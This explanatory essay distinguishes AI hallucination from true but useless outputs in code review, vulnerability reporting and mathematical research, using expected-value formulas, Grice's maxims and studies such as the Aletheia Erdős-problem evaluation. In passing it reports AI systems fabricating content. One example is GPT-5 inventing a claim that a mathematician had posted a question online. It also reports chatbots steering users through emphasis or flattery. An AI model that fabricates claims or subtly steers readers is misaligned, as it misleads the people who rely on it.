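# Correct but useless AI outputs: how they differ from hallucination and how to measure them

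## The kinds of AI output at issue and how they are usually scored

Large language models learn patterns from large collections of text and use them to reply to a user's request, or prompt. Their best-known failure is hallucination, in which the model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. A correct but useless output is true, but its expected benefit to the reader doesn't justify the time and effort of reading and checking it. The reader may already know the point, the point may be trivial, or the model may have put a real fact in the wrong category. This failure matters most in work that produces a list of items for someone else to read and act on. The best evidence comes from code review, security reporting and research assistance.

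### What people ask the models to do

In code review, a programmer inspects a colleague's change before it is added to the main version of a program. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and develop code together, the author submits the change as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code changes into a project (GitHub documentation, *Pull requests*). The reviewer sees a description of the change, the results of automated tests, and the lines added or removed. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into steps. Somebody first decides which changes to review and how soon. The reviewer then gathers background, such as the affected files and the problem that prompted the change, reads the code for faulty logic, breaches of the project's standards and new risks, and leaves comments. The author revises the change,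 and the cycle repeats until it is ready to merge.

AI code review tools mostly use a language model to write their comments. By March 2026, one such tool, Copilot code review, carried out more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. It averaged about 5.1 comments per review and made none in 29% of reviews.

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker could exploit. A vulnerability report is a message, often private, that describes the defect to the people who can fix it. In open source software, whose code anyone may read, those people are the maintainers, who merge changes and decide what goes into a release. Many are volunteers, and one- or two-person groups develop most open source code, according to the Open Source Security Foundation's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures*.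 The guide recommends that reporters give enough detail for the maintainer to reproduce the problem and estimate its severity, or how much harm it could do under realistic conditions. The rules for the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, are stricter. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page requires four items: the affected versions, a description of the problem, the conditions that trigger it, and a reproducer, which is a script or series of steps that makes the bug happen.

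A language model can do nearly all of the reporter's work, from reading the source code and proposing a defect to writing the reproducer and drafting the message. The maintainer triages the reports, deciding which deserve attention, in what order, and who should handle them. According to the kernel page, a significant fraction of the reports that reach the kernel's security team come from AI-assisted code reviews.

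Research assistance is less structured. A scientist may ask a model to find relevant papers, look for a pattern in some data, suggest a hypothesis or attempt a proof. The reply might be a reading list, a candidate explanation or a claimed result, and the scientist wants it to contain something they did not have before. The reply has no required fields, and there is no merge to show whether the scientist used it, so an outsider has much more trouble telling whether it was useful.

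A finding here means any single item that an AI system reports, whether a review comment, a claimed bug or a research result.

### Hallucination, and why graders look for truth

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes hallucinations as plausible but false statements. In its example, the company's staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's PhD dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) also count content unsupported by external evidence as hallucination.

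*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. With chatbots it came to mean any factual error. The paper proposes a single definition meant to cover these uses. The evaluator first chooses a reference (a document, a database, the state of a web page) and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources, then splits the output into separate claims. The output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false according to that reference. A claim that nobody can settle counts as unknown.

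Researchers still don't agree on what "hallucination" means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve the word for errors stated with confidence, which would exclude a wrong guess introduced by "I am not sure".

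False statements get this attention because the harm they do is easy to see. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, lists a transcription system that put fabricated content into records of medical conversations, an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares and drew the airline into a legal dispute, and invented citations in court filings. Truth is also easier to grade than usefulness. Anyone with access to a library catalogue can check a dissertation title without knowing who asked for it, but whether the title was worth telling depends on who asked and what they already knew.

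Most tests measure whether answers are correct, and few developers have adopted the minority of tests built specifically to catch hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. OpenAI's article on the paper compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, with 24% of its answers correct against 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and the newer model on only 26%, because the newer one declined to answer about half of them. Kalai and colleagues want graders to penalize a confident error more heavily than an abstention. That would be an improvement for hallucination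 but would not address useless truths, because answers would still be graded only as right, wrong or missing, and a true statement of no use to anyone would count as right.

### Benchmarks, ground truth and judges

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare systems on equal terms. Scoring needs a ground truth, the answers that the benchmark's makers treat as correct. For a short factual question, this is a reference answer. For code review, it may be a list of the bugs in each pull request, which the makers compile from human reviewers' comments or from bugs they planted themselves. The list can be incomplete, in which case a model loses points for reporting a real bug that isn't on it.

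Comparing free text with a ground truth takes judgment, and expert judgment is slow and expensive, so many evaluators use an LLM judge. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes an LLM judge as a powerful language model that receives grading instructions and scores the output of other models.

It is unclear how far judge models can be trusted. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 of them over 541,000 judgments. Some moved as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks. Judges that repeated their own verdicts consistently often had a severe position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. So a judge that has been shown to check facts well still needs a separate test of whether it can decide which facts are important.

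### Ten comments on one change

Suppose a pull request contains two serious bugs. One charges a customer twice if they press the payment button twice, and the other sometimes deletes the wrong customer's records. An AI reviewer leaves ten comments. One wrongly warns that a value might be missing, when an earlier line rules that out. One correctly describes the double charge. The other eight correctly point out style problems, such as a variable name that breaks the project's convention or a spelling mistake in a note to other programmers. No comment mentions the deleted records.

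| Measure | Definition | The ten comments |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | Share of the claims that are true, whatever their value | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| Precision (for serious bugs) | Share of the reported findings that are of the kind sought | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| Recall (for serious bugs) | Share of the things sought that the reviewer reported | 1 of 2, or 50% |

Precision depends on what the reader was looking for. For a team that wanted style remarks, the same ten comments would have a precision of 80%. Factual precision is 90% whatever the team wanted. Deleting the eight style remarks leaves the author with two comments to read instead of ten and removes no information about serious bugs. Precision for serious bugs rises from 10% to 50%, while recall stays the same. Factual precision drops from 90% to 50%, because one of the two remaining comments is false.

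Factual precision comes from work on longer texts. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had language models write short biographies, split each one into "atomic facts" (short sentences with one piece of information each), and checked every fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies the model agreed to write. The version of ChatGPT available at the time scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Min and colleagues say that they weight every fact equally and leave recall for later work, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

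The human annotators could also mark a fact as irrelevant to the request, and the published figures add up only if irrelevant facts lowered the score. PerplexityAI's score dropped considerably for this reason, since it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. The original measure therefore penalized facts that were plainly off the subject, but not trivial facts about it.

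Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, add the missing measure of recall. They collect reference facts from documents about the topic and have an LLM judge rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic, then combine the two ratings into an importance score. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the reference facts. If the double charge in the running example had an importance of 0.9 and the deleted records 0.3, weighted recall would be 0.9 ÷ 1.2, or 75%. With the two weights swapped, it would be 25%. This is a clear improvement, but the weights apply only to recall, so a trivial true claim still counts as much as a vital one in their formula for factual precision.

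The 90% also assumes that the checker can recognize a true comment. Automated checkers search for supporting evidence, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) notes that when they find none, they give a true claim the same label as a false one. Changing the evidence to the subject's own Wikipedia article lowered the measured precision of biographies by about twenty points for methods that produce long answers. On claims where two human annotators agreed, one widely used checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. In the running example, a checker without the project's style guide might well reject several of the eight style remarks, and the score would then count unconfirmed remarks as false.

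Developers can record the difference with an option that GitHub (2026) added in August, which lets them close a Copilot comment as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". They would mark the false warning "Incorrect" and the double charge "Addressed". They would presumably mark many of the style remarks "Won't fix", although they might also choose that label because they lack time.

### Three ways to be true and useless

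A finding is redundant if it is true but the reader already knows it, the public record already contains it, or somebody has already reported it. For example, a model might offer a chemist a reaction as a new idea when another laboratory published it years ago. A finding is misprioritized if it gets more or less prominence than its importance warrants, as when the AI reviewer puts eight remarks about style above the one comment on the double charge. It is miscategorized if it rests on a real fact but is given the wrong kind or severity, as when somebody reports a kernel crash that only the machine's administrator can cause as a security hole. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, a change to the kernel's reporting rules, classes such a crash as an ordinary bug.

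## When a true output is useless, and how that differs from a false one

### The expected value of a comment

Anyone who builds an AI code reviewer has to decide which suspected problems it should mention. OpenAI trained such a reviewer for Codex, its programming assistant. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they wanted the expected benefit of each finding to outweigh the cost of checking it and the damage from a false alarm. They looked for findings that maximize this quantity:

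P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) is one minus that. The cost saved is the trouble that a correct comment spares people. The cost of checking applies in either case, because the developer has to check the comment to find out whether it is right. A false alarm does further damage if, for example, it leads the developer to change code that was working.

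Trębacz and colleagues give no values for these terms. The numbers below are invented, and they count minutes of a developer's time.

| | Remark about a typo | Warning of a serious bug |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is correct | 95% | 40% |
| Time saved if correct | 1 | 300 |
| Time to check | 3 | 20 |
| Further cost if it is a false alarm | 10 | 10 |
| Expected value | 0.95 × 1 − 3 − 0.05 × 10 = −2.55 | 0.4 × 300 − 20 − 0.6 × 10 = +94 |

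The developer should still want to see the warning, even though it is more likely wrong than right. The typo remark is almost certainly right but wastes about two and a half minutes.

Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability of being right at which a comment is worth making: (time to check + time lost to a false alarm) ÷ (time saved + time lost to a false alarm). For the warning, that is 30 ÷ 310, or about 10%. For the typo, it is 13 ÷ 11, or about 118%. Even if the reviewer were certain about the typo, the developer would spend three minutes to save one, so the comment would be correct but useless.

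Trębacz and colleagues accept that a technically correct remark about style can have negative value, such as one pointing out a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. They let developers adjust what is worth flagging through written instructions for a task or a whole project. This makes sense because the same typo might matter a good deal in a published manual.

The formula values each comment separately, so it leaves out the chance that useless comments will keep the author from reading a useful one. In the earlier example of ten comments, suppose catching the double charge saves 300 minutes and checking that comment takes 20, so the comment is worth 280 minutes. Each of the eight style remarks saves one minute and takes three, so together they lose 16. The false warning loses 30 if it takes 20 minutes to check and does 10 minutes of further damage. The whole review is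 still worth 234 minutes if the author reads all of it. But if the style remarks come first, some authors will close the review before they reach the double charge. If the remarks raise the chance of that by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 28 minutes, more than the 16 lost by reading them.

### Information that changes a decision

The cost saved is the hardest term to estimate, because it depends on what the developer would have done without the comment. *Information Value Theory*, Ronald Howard's 1966 paper on decision theory, accounts for this exactly by defining the value of a piece of information as the expected result of the best decision made with it, minus that of the best decision made without it. In Howard's example, a construction company is bidding for a contract. If it knew the lowest rival bid, it could bid just below that, or stay out if winning would mean a loss.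 The most it should pay to learn the rival bid is the resulting increase in its expected profit.

The same calculation works for a bug. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a change contains a serious one. Releasing the bug would waste 300 minutes. Rewriting the suspect code would take 90 minutes and would certainly remove the bug. Releasing the code as it stands would waste an expected 0.4 × 300 = 120 minutes, so the developer does better to rewrite it. Suppose a reviewer can tell the developer for certain whether the bug exists. The developer would then rewrite the code only if it does, which would take an expected 0.4 × 90 = 36 minutes. The information saves an expected 90 − 36 = 54 minutes, or 34 if the check takes 20 minutes.

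All of that value comes from the case in which the code is fine and the developer can skip the rewrite. If the reviewer correctly reports that the bug exists, the developer rewrites the code as already planned, so a true report of a serious bug can save nothing. Someone who entered the full 300 minutes in OpenAI's formula would credit that report with saving five hours.

A redundant finding has no value by Howard's definition, because a reader who already knows it will make the same decision after hearing it again. A new fact, even an important one, also has no value if it couldn't change any decision the reader might make.

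This test works well for code review, where somebody has to merge the change or send it back, but less well for research. A scientist who reads about an unfamiliar method may have no decision to make at the time and may find a use for it three years later. The theory can in principle include that later decision, but nobody can quantify it reliably. A strict evaluator would therefore mark down some background reading that later turns out to matter.

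### Truth and relevance in conversation

The philosopher Paul Grice drew a similar line between truth and usefulness in ordinary talk in *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975). He starts from the idea that people in a conversation usually share some purpose and expect each other to contribute to it, and he sorts the rules they follow into four groups. Under Quality, which covers truth, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Under Quantity, they should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Relation has a single rule, "Be relevant." Under Manner, they should be clear, brief and orderly.

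Grice illustrates his conversational maxims with practical tasks. If he is mending a car and needs four screws, he expects his helper to hand him four, not two or six. If he needs sugar for a cake, he does not expect salt. While he is mixing the ingredients, he does not expect a good book, or even an oven cloth, which might be useful later. The salt corresponds to a hallucination. The extra screws and the book correspond to correct but useless outputs, since nothing is wrong with them but they do not help with the task.

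A redundant finding breaks Grice's maxim against giving too much information. A code review that lists eight style comments before a bug that charges customers twice breaks his maxims on relevance and orderliness. A hallucination breaks a maxim of Quality, which concerns truthfulness, at least if we set aside whether a language model believes anything.

Grice was unsure about the rule against excess. He noted that one could call telling people too much "merely a waste of time" rather than a real breach of cooperation. He also thought truth might be more basic than the other rules, because they perhaps apply only once a speaker is being truthful, and because people criticize a long-winded speaker less harshly than a dishonest one. That seems right for a friend who talks too much, but less clearly right for software that can produce remarks faster than anyone can read them, because wasted time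 is most of the harm it does.

The maxims also don't provide a way to measure uselessness. Grice calls it exceedingly difficult to say what relevance is and how it shifts during a conversation, and he leaves both questions for later work. He can explain why a remark about spelling is out of place in an urgent security review, but measuring the harm it does requires something like OpenAI's formula.

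### Why this is a separate failure

There are four arguments for treating useless truths separately from hallucinations. One is that a truth check does not detect them. In the running example, a stricter check would have removed the one false warning and left all eight style remarks in place. *Problem Patterns in AI*, a consultant's essay on the faults of AI writing, makes the same point about prose, that removing every factual error would leave much of what readers dislike. The essay separates problems of truth from problems of judgment, such as treating every point as equally significant. This classification is one practitioner's, and the essay does not test it.

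Detecting a useless output also requires knowing about the reader and the task. Whether a review comment about a badly named variable is useful depends on whether the code is a throwaway experiment, whether the team cares about the naming convention, and whether a colleague has already pointed out the problem. None of this information is in the comment, and much of it isn't in the code either.

Greater accuracy does not make a true but useless output useful. In the worked example, raising the typo remark from 95% to complete certainty only improved its value from −2.55 minutes to −2, because the remark has no benefit even when it is correct. Accuracy does help with comments that could save a lot of time if they were right, such as the warning of a serious bug, whose value would rise from +94 minutes to +280.

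Finally, a hallucination harms readers who believe it, whereas a useless truth harms readers by taking up their attention, whether or not they believe it. Checking every claim protects readers from hallucinations, but those who check most carefully also lose the most time to useless truths.

Engineers who design alarm systems draw the same distinction. A false alarm signals a condition that does not exist, while a nuisance alarm signals a real condition that needs no response. A smoke detector with a faulty sensor gives false alarms, and one that goes off because of smoke from burnt toast gives nuisance alarms. A better sensor would fix the false alarms but would still detect the toast smoke, so the householder has to move the detector or change its threshold. Both kinds of alarm can lead people to stop responding, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

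*Output Vacuity (Slop)*, an entry in a personal wiki, applies this to AI assistants in nuclear control rooms. In one example, the assistant lists instrument drift, a change in heat and flow, and a faulty controller as possible causes of a reading, although a recalibration record it already has clearly points to instrument drift. Operators who keep getting such text may stop evaluating it and so miss the occasional message that matters. This mechanism is plausible, but the entry gives no measurements to show how strong the effect is. It also describes text too vague to refute, whereas most useless code review comments are specific and easy to check, such as one pointing out a misspelled word.

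The claim about attention therefore has the weakest support of the four here. The time spent on checking follows directly from the definition, but the larger harm, that readers start to ignore the good findings too, needs empirical evidence. Trębacz and colleagues clearly believe this happens. They accepted that their reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer unhelpful comments, reasoning that people bypass noisy tools.

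### How readers judge "slop"

Some of the best evidence on whether people separate usefulness from truth comes from research on "slop", a popular word for low-quality text, images and video made with AI. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand the word, counts only two empirical attempts to make it measurable, one of them on TikTok and Instagram videos.

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people from fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define slop, and grouped their answers into three themes. Information utility covers density (how much substance there is for the length) and relevance to the task. Information quality covers factual errors and bias. Style quality covers problems such as repetition, poor organization and unsuitable tone. Nine of the 19 mentioned relevance and seven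 mentioned factuality. The taxonomy scores usefulness and truth separately because the participants described uselessness and falsehood as different faults.

Shaib and colleagues then had professional copy-editors mark faults in news articles, some written by people, and in short AI answers to search queries. One passage that all three editors marked as irrelevant explained how Roman physicians repaired gladiators' facial injuries and how Renaissance surgeons wrote down their techniques. The editors could decide that the article would be better without this passage whether or not the history was accurate. Of the texts used to measure agreement, 69% had relevance problems and 31% had factual problems.

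Every type of fault made an editor more likely to call a text slop, and relevance was the strongest predictor overall. Utility and style mattered most for news articles, while factual errors and poor structure mattered most for the short answers. This is roughly consistent with people judging a text by what they want from it. Someone who types a question into a search engine mainly wants the right answer, and an answer of about 55 words has little room for digressions.

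The editors agreed much less about relevance than about facts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.75 for factuality, 0.55 for density and 0.24 for relevance. They barely agreed on whether a whole text was slop. This fits the claim that judging usefulness requires knowing the reader, since each editor had to imagine one. Low agreement among the people who supply the ground truth also limits how well any automatic measure of usefulness can perform.

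Language models were bad at identifying slop. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini the editors' own guide. The models labeled between 3% and 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors had flagged about 35%. The models identified at most 12% of the texts the editors had flagged. These models are now old, and later ones may do better. But the editors agreed little with one another about which texts were slop, so part of the gap would probably remain with a stronger model.

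Factual errors are among the things that make output slop, so slop is not the same as correct but useless output. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) disputes that slop is worthless. It argues that slop meets a demand for very specific content that would not be worth a human creator's time, and that critics have wrongly dismissed popular art before. The paper describes typical slop as superficially competent, made with far less effort than it would take without AI, and easy to produce in bulk. It lists "instrumental utility" as one of three ways in which slop varies, meaning whether somebody made it to accomplish a particular goal. A work memo has a goal, and a surreal picture may not. Instrumental utility differs from usefulness to a reader, since a memo can serve its author's purpose and still waste the time of everyone who receives it.

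A text is useful to a reader if its benefit outweighs the effort of reading it, however little effort it took to produce. *Problem Patterns in AI* repeats a popular definition of slop as anything that takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce. That definition can mislead, because it would count as slop a valuable proof that a mathematician obtained with one short request and then spent a week reading.

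### The accuracy paradox

In *Beyond Accuracy*, legal scholars Li, Yi and Chen (2025) point out that regulators and AI companies mostly treat hallucination as a lack of accuracy. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which trying to reduce hallucination by raising accuracy can make other harms worse. They argue that as a system gets more accurate, users start to assume that each answer is right and stop checking. If one or two answers in a thousand are still wrong, in law or medicine for instance, users are then less likely to catch those errors.

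They also describe a blind spot for output that is "not inaccurate". A response can avoid every factual error and still steer the reader through its emphasis, tone or order. In one of their examples, a user reported that ChatGPT recommended a nutrition program, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. The program existed, so a fact-checker would have had nothing to correct.

This supports the claim that a truth check misses important faults, but Li and colleagues are mostly concerned with over-trust and manipulation, where the reader accepts the system's output too readily. Useless comments in a code review have the opposite effect if the developer learns to ignore the tool because of them. Both could happen with the same tool. A developer might skim past twenty remarks about style and then take the absence of any serious warning as proof that the code is safe.

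The argument is also conceptual. Li and colleagues draw on other people's research about trust and persuasion, and they don't test whether a more accurate model produces more of the output they worry about. They also don't claim that accuracy makes output trivial, which is a separate hypothesis that needs its own evidence. They define hallucination broadly enough that their table of examples includes flattery, oversimplification and a false impression of consensus. This breadth may help to persuade a regulator who has only one word for AI errors, but it is a disadvantage for an evaluator, because a single hallucination rate would then combine faults with quite different causes and remedies.

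### Where the line blurs

A wrong severity label is itself a false claim, so one might call a whole report a hallucination if it labels a crash a critical vulnerability when only the machine's administrator can cause it. This objection is at least partly right. Under the unified definition of Liu, Gangal and colleagues, one false claim is enough, provided there is an agreed reference for severity, such as the kernel's rule on these crashes.

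A report that mislabels a real crash as a vulnerability still differs from an invented one, because anyone who runs the reproducer will see the crash. The maintainer should relabel the report and perhaps fix the bug, whereas a report about a function that does not exist should be discarded. Many projects also have no written rule for what counts as a vulnerability, and experienced people can disagree about how much harm a defect would do. Miscategorized findings are therefore a mixed case, in which the defect is real but the label may be false, debatable or missing. As projects write down their rules, more labels will become checkable, and more of these findings will contain an error that a fact-checker could catch.

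An irrelevant remark can also mislead, because making it implies that it matters. In Grice's example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The statement is true, but it suggests that the friend might be tempted to steal. Grice calls such a suggestion an implicature and points out that it can be false even when the words are true. He also notes that hearers may assume that excess information has a particular point. A spelling remark at the top of a code review could likewise suggest that there is nothing worse to report.

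The best reply uses another of Grice's observations, that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words. Suppose the reviewer writes "minor, safe to ignore" beside each of the eight style remarks. The author is no longer misled but still has eight more items to get past. The label makes each remark quicker to skip, which helps, but it doesn't make the remark useful. A developer who has learned that a tool comments on everything won't take its comments as a sign of importance in the first place, so they waste the developer's time without being misleading. Uselessness is harder to separate from falsehood in rankings. If a tool claims to list problems in order of importance and puts a typo first, the order itself is a false claim. Detecting that error requires knowledge of what matters to the reader, which an ordinary truth check doesn't require.

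Some researchers count irrelevance as hallucination. In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a set of LLM judges to catch bad AI comments in code review at the software company Atlassian. Under their formal definition, a comment is hallucinated if at least one of its claims lacks direct support in the changed lines. But the instructions to the judge describe a broader fault, "context misalignment", which also includes material that is irrelevant or outside the scope of the change. In the most elaborate version of the judge, even a comment with a sound factual basis may count as a hallucination if it raises an unrelated security concern or proposes a speculative reorganization of the code.

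Researchers can put false comments and out-of-scope comments in one category, and a company that wants to remove both has some reason to use one filter. But that category can also include valuable truths. For example, a reviewer might notice that the function next to the changed lines exposes customers' passwords. That comment is outside the scope of the change, but it may be very useful.

The results also suggest that the merged category does not track usefulness very well. The best version of HalluJudge achieved precision and recall of 0.85 on 143 hand-labelled comments. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues then compared HalluJudge's verdicts with the reactions of working developers. Of 557 comments that drew a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, 370 (66%) got a thumbs-up. Among the comments that HalluJudge accepted, 67% to 72% did, depending on the version. The published rates imply that the version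 that did best on the hand-labelled comments accepted about 360 of these comments and rejected about 200, and that developers approved of roughly two-thirds of each group.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues describe this as good alignment with developers' preferences, but it looks more like almost no relationship. Thumbs are a crude signal, since people click them out of politeness or personal taste, and most comments got no reaction. The judge may also have made more mistakes on these comments than on the hand-labelled ones. Still, about a third of the comments that passed the check got a thumbs-down, and Tantithamthavorn and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may not cover redundant remarks about style or comments with too little detail to act on. A team that wants to know whether its reviewer is useful should measure that separately.

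The last objection is that usefulness depends on the reader, not the output. An expert may lose two and a half minutes to a remark about a naming convention, while a new employee learns the convention from the same remark and avoids the mistake for months. If the remark saves the new employee ten minutes, its expected value in the worked example rises from −2.55 minutes to 0.95 × 10 − 3 − 0.5 = +6 minutes. Kommers and colleagues give a similar example from entertainment, where a video of somebody dancing is of little interest unless the dancer is in your family.

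Usefulness depends on the reader, which the definition allows for by referring to "its reader". It can still be measured if the evaluator first states who the reader is, what they already know and what they are trying to do, and then judges whether the finding is worth the effort of checking. Some findings, such as the fifth report of the same bug, are useless to nearly everyone who might receive them. To check whether a finding is true, the evaluator also has to choose a reference, but the verdict is then the same for every reader, whereas a verdict on usefulness varies with the reader.

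When nobody has specified the reader, an output can be useless without the system having made a mistake it could have been expected to avoid. A model that receives a question without context may have no way to tell whether the reader is a student or a specialist, so an answer that is useless to the specialist may have been a sensible guess. Grice compares information to money, which people often give without knowing what the recipient will use it for.

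## Research results that are already known or beside the point, and how novelty is measured

### New compared with what?

A research result can be new to its reader, new to the public record, or new within its batch of outputs. It can be new in one of these senses but not another.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) describes how the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. The model first gave several faulty arguments, and at one point it invented a claim that one of them had already asked the question on a website. It then produced an elegant and correct proof. The two were excited until they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result, with exactly the same proof, nearly three years earlier. They could tell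 that the invented claim was false because it was about one of them, but nothing in the correct proof showed that it was already known.

An AI result can also appear new to the published literature but teach specialists almost nothing. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe an AI answer to one part of a number theory problem. They found no earlier published answer, but they say the argument is certainly well known to experts and about as hard as an exercise for graduate students.

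An AI output can be new to the literature but repeat another output from the same batch. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra several times on a conjecture from 1931, and it disproved the conjecture twice. Nobody had published a disproof before, but the two looked essentially the same, so a reader of one would gain little from the other. A second report of the same software vulnerability, or a review comment that repeats a colleague's, also adds little.

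### The Gemini study of 700 open problems

The most detailed count of correct but useless research results comes from mathematics. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems in papers scattered over many decades, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, has cataloged them on a website since 2023. According to Bubeck and colleagues, the label "open" on the site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one, so an "open" problem may already have been solved.

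Between December 2 and 9, 2025, Feng and colleagues gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia, which checks its own proofs in ordinary language, returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians who mostly weren't specialists in the relevant areas quickly narrowed these to 27 promising ones. Specialists then examined the 27 and consulted outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new. The team set aside 12 of the 212 answers as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200.

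| Outcome | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |
| Intended question, but already in the literature | 8 | 4% |
| Intended question, and apparently new | 5 | 2.5% |

A perfect checker that removed all 137 flawed answers would have saved the mathematicians a great deal of work. But of the 63 answers left, 50 (79%) would have been correct yet useless to anyone hoping for a solution, because they failed to address the question. Only 5 (8%) appeared to be new.

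For five of the eight answers already in the literature, Aletheia had found a published solution and pointed to it. For the other three, it worked out a correct solution that the mathematicians later found in earlier work.

Two of the five apparently new results were full solutions, and three answered one part of a longer problem. Feng and colleagues judged that none deserved a research paper by itself. They thought most highly of a proof that a certain kind of infinite sum is always irrational. Mathematicians and AI later generalized that proof in a paper.

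These figures describe a system from December 2025, and AI has since proved much more important results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists many of them. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many mathematicians consider that result worthy of a top journal. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. In November Alpöge, working with Claude, released a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The communities for the proof language Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*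 (2026).

AI mathematics is therefore no longer limited to problems that few people cared about, and a current model would probably do much better than 5 in 200. But a stronger model can also produce far more for people to read. Liu reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, from about 4,000 attempted problems, and that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release.

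### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

The 50 answers that missed the question contained valid proofs. Feng and colleagues call these answers mathematically meaningless because they settled a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, and often a trivial one. Usually, Aletheia had interpreted a technical term in a legitimate but unintended sense. One such term was "convolution", a way of combining two sequences. Additive convolution uses pairs of numbers that add up to a given number, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to it, so a question that is hard for one can be easy for the other.

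Bloom's site explains which conventions it follows, but the team had not given Aletheia this information. The figure of 50 in 63 therefore partly reflects the prompt and is not a fixed property of the model. A model given the conventions would presumably miss the point less often.

In other cases the question was faulty. Somebody had left out a condition or copied the problem wrongly, which made it too easy. Problem 75, about infinite graphs (networks of points and lines), was not trivial as stated, and Aletheia solved it correctly. Outside experts then told the team that it was not the intended problem. The website had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős, but he had misstated it there, though he stated it correctly in two other papers.

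To find this error, readers had to know what Erdős was trying to ask, which in this case meant comparing several of his papers. Checking the proof more carefully would not have revealed it.

Sometimes a question has several interesting readings. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a problem about the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with more than one technical meaning. Another AI system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under a second, while a third version remains open. These results seem useful, as long as nobody presents one of them as the whole answer, because they show how the answer depends on the definition.

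Mathematicians can also disagree about what the intended question is. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of computer-checkable problem statements, counts this as establishing two of the four alternatives in the official statement of a Millennium Prize problem. Liu says that this is not the unforced Millennium problem, and that the forced version is expected to be much easier and is less interesting. A proof can therefore fit the official wording and still disappoint experts. This case is much milder than Aletheia's trivial answers because the result was new and difficult.

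A proof that misses the point may also be useful to a different reader. The 50 proofs Aletheia produced by misreading problems were no use to somebody who hoped for a solution, but they showed Bloom, who maintains the list of problems, where its wording needed work. Feng and colleagues planned to propose corrected statements for those problems.

### Why checking novelty took longer than checking correctness

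The last step was unexpectedly the hardest for Feng and colleagues. Their specialists spent the most time checking whether a correct solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. At one point they believed nine of the solutions were new and produced autonomously. That number fell to five as they searched further and showed the solutions to outside experts, although nobody had found a new mistake in the proofs.

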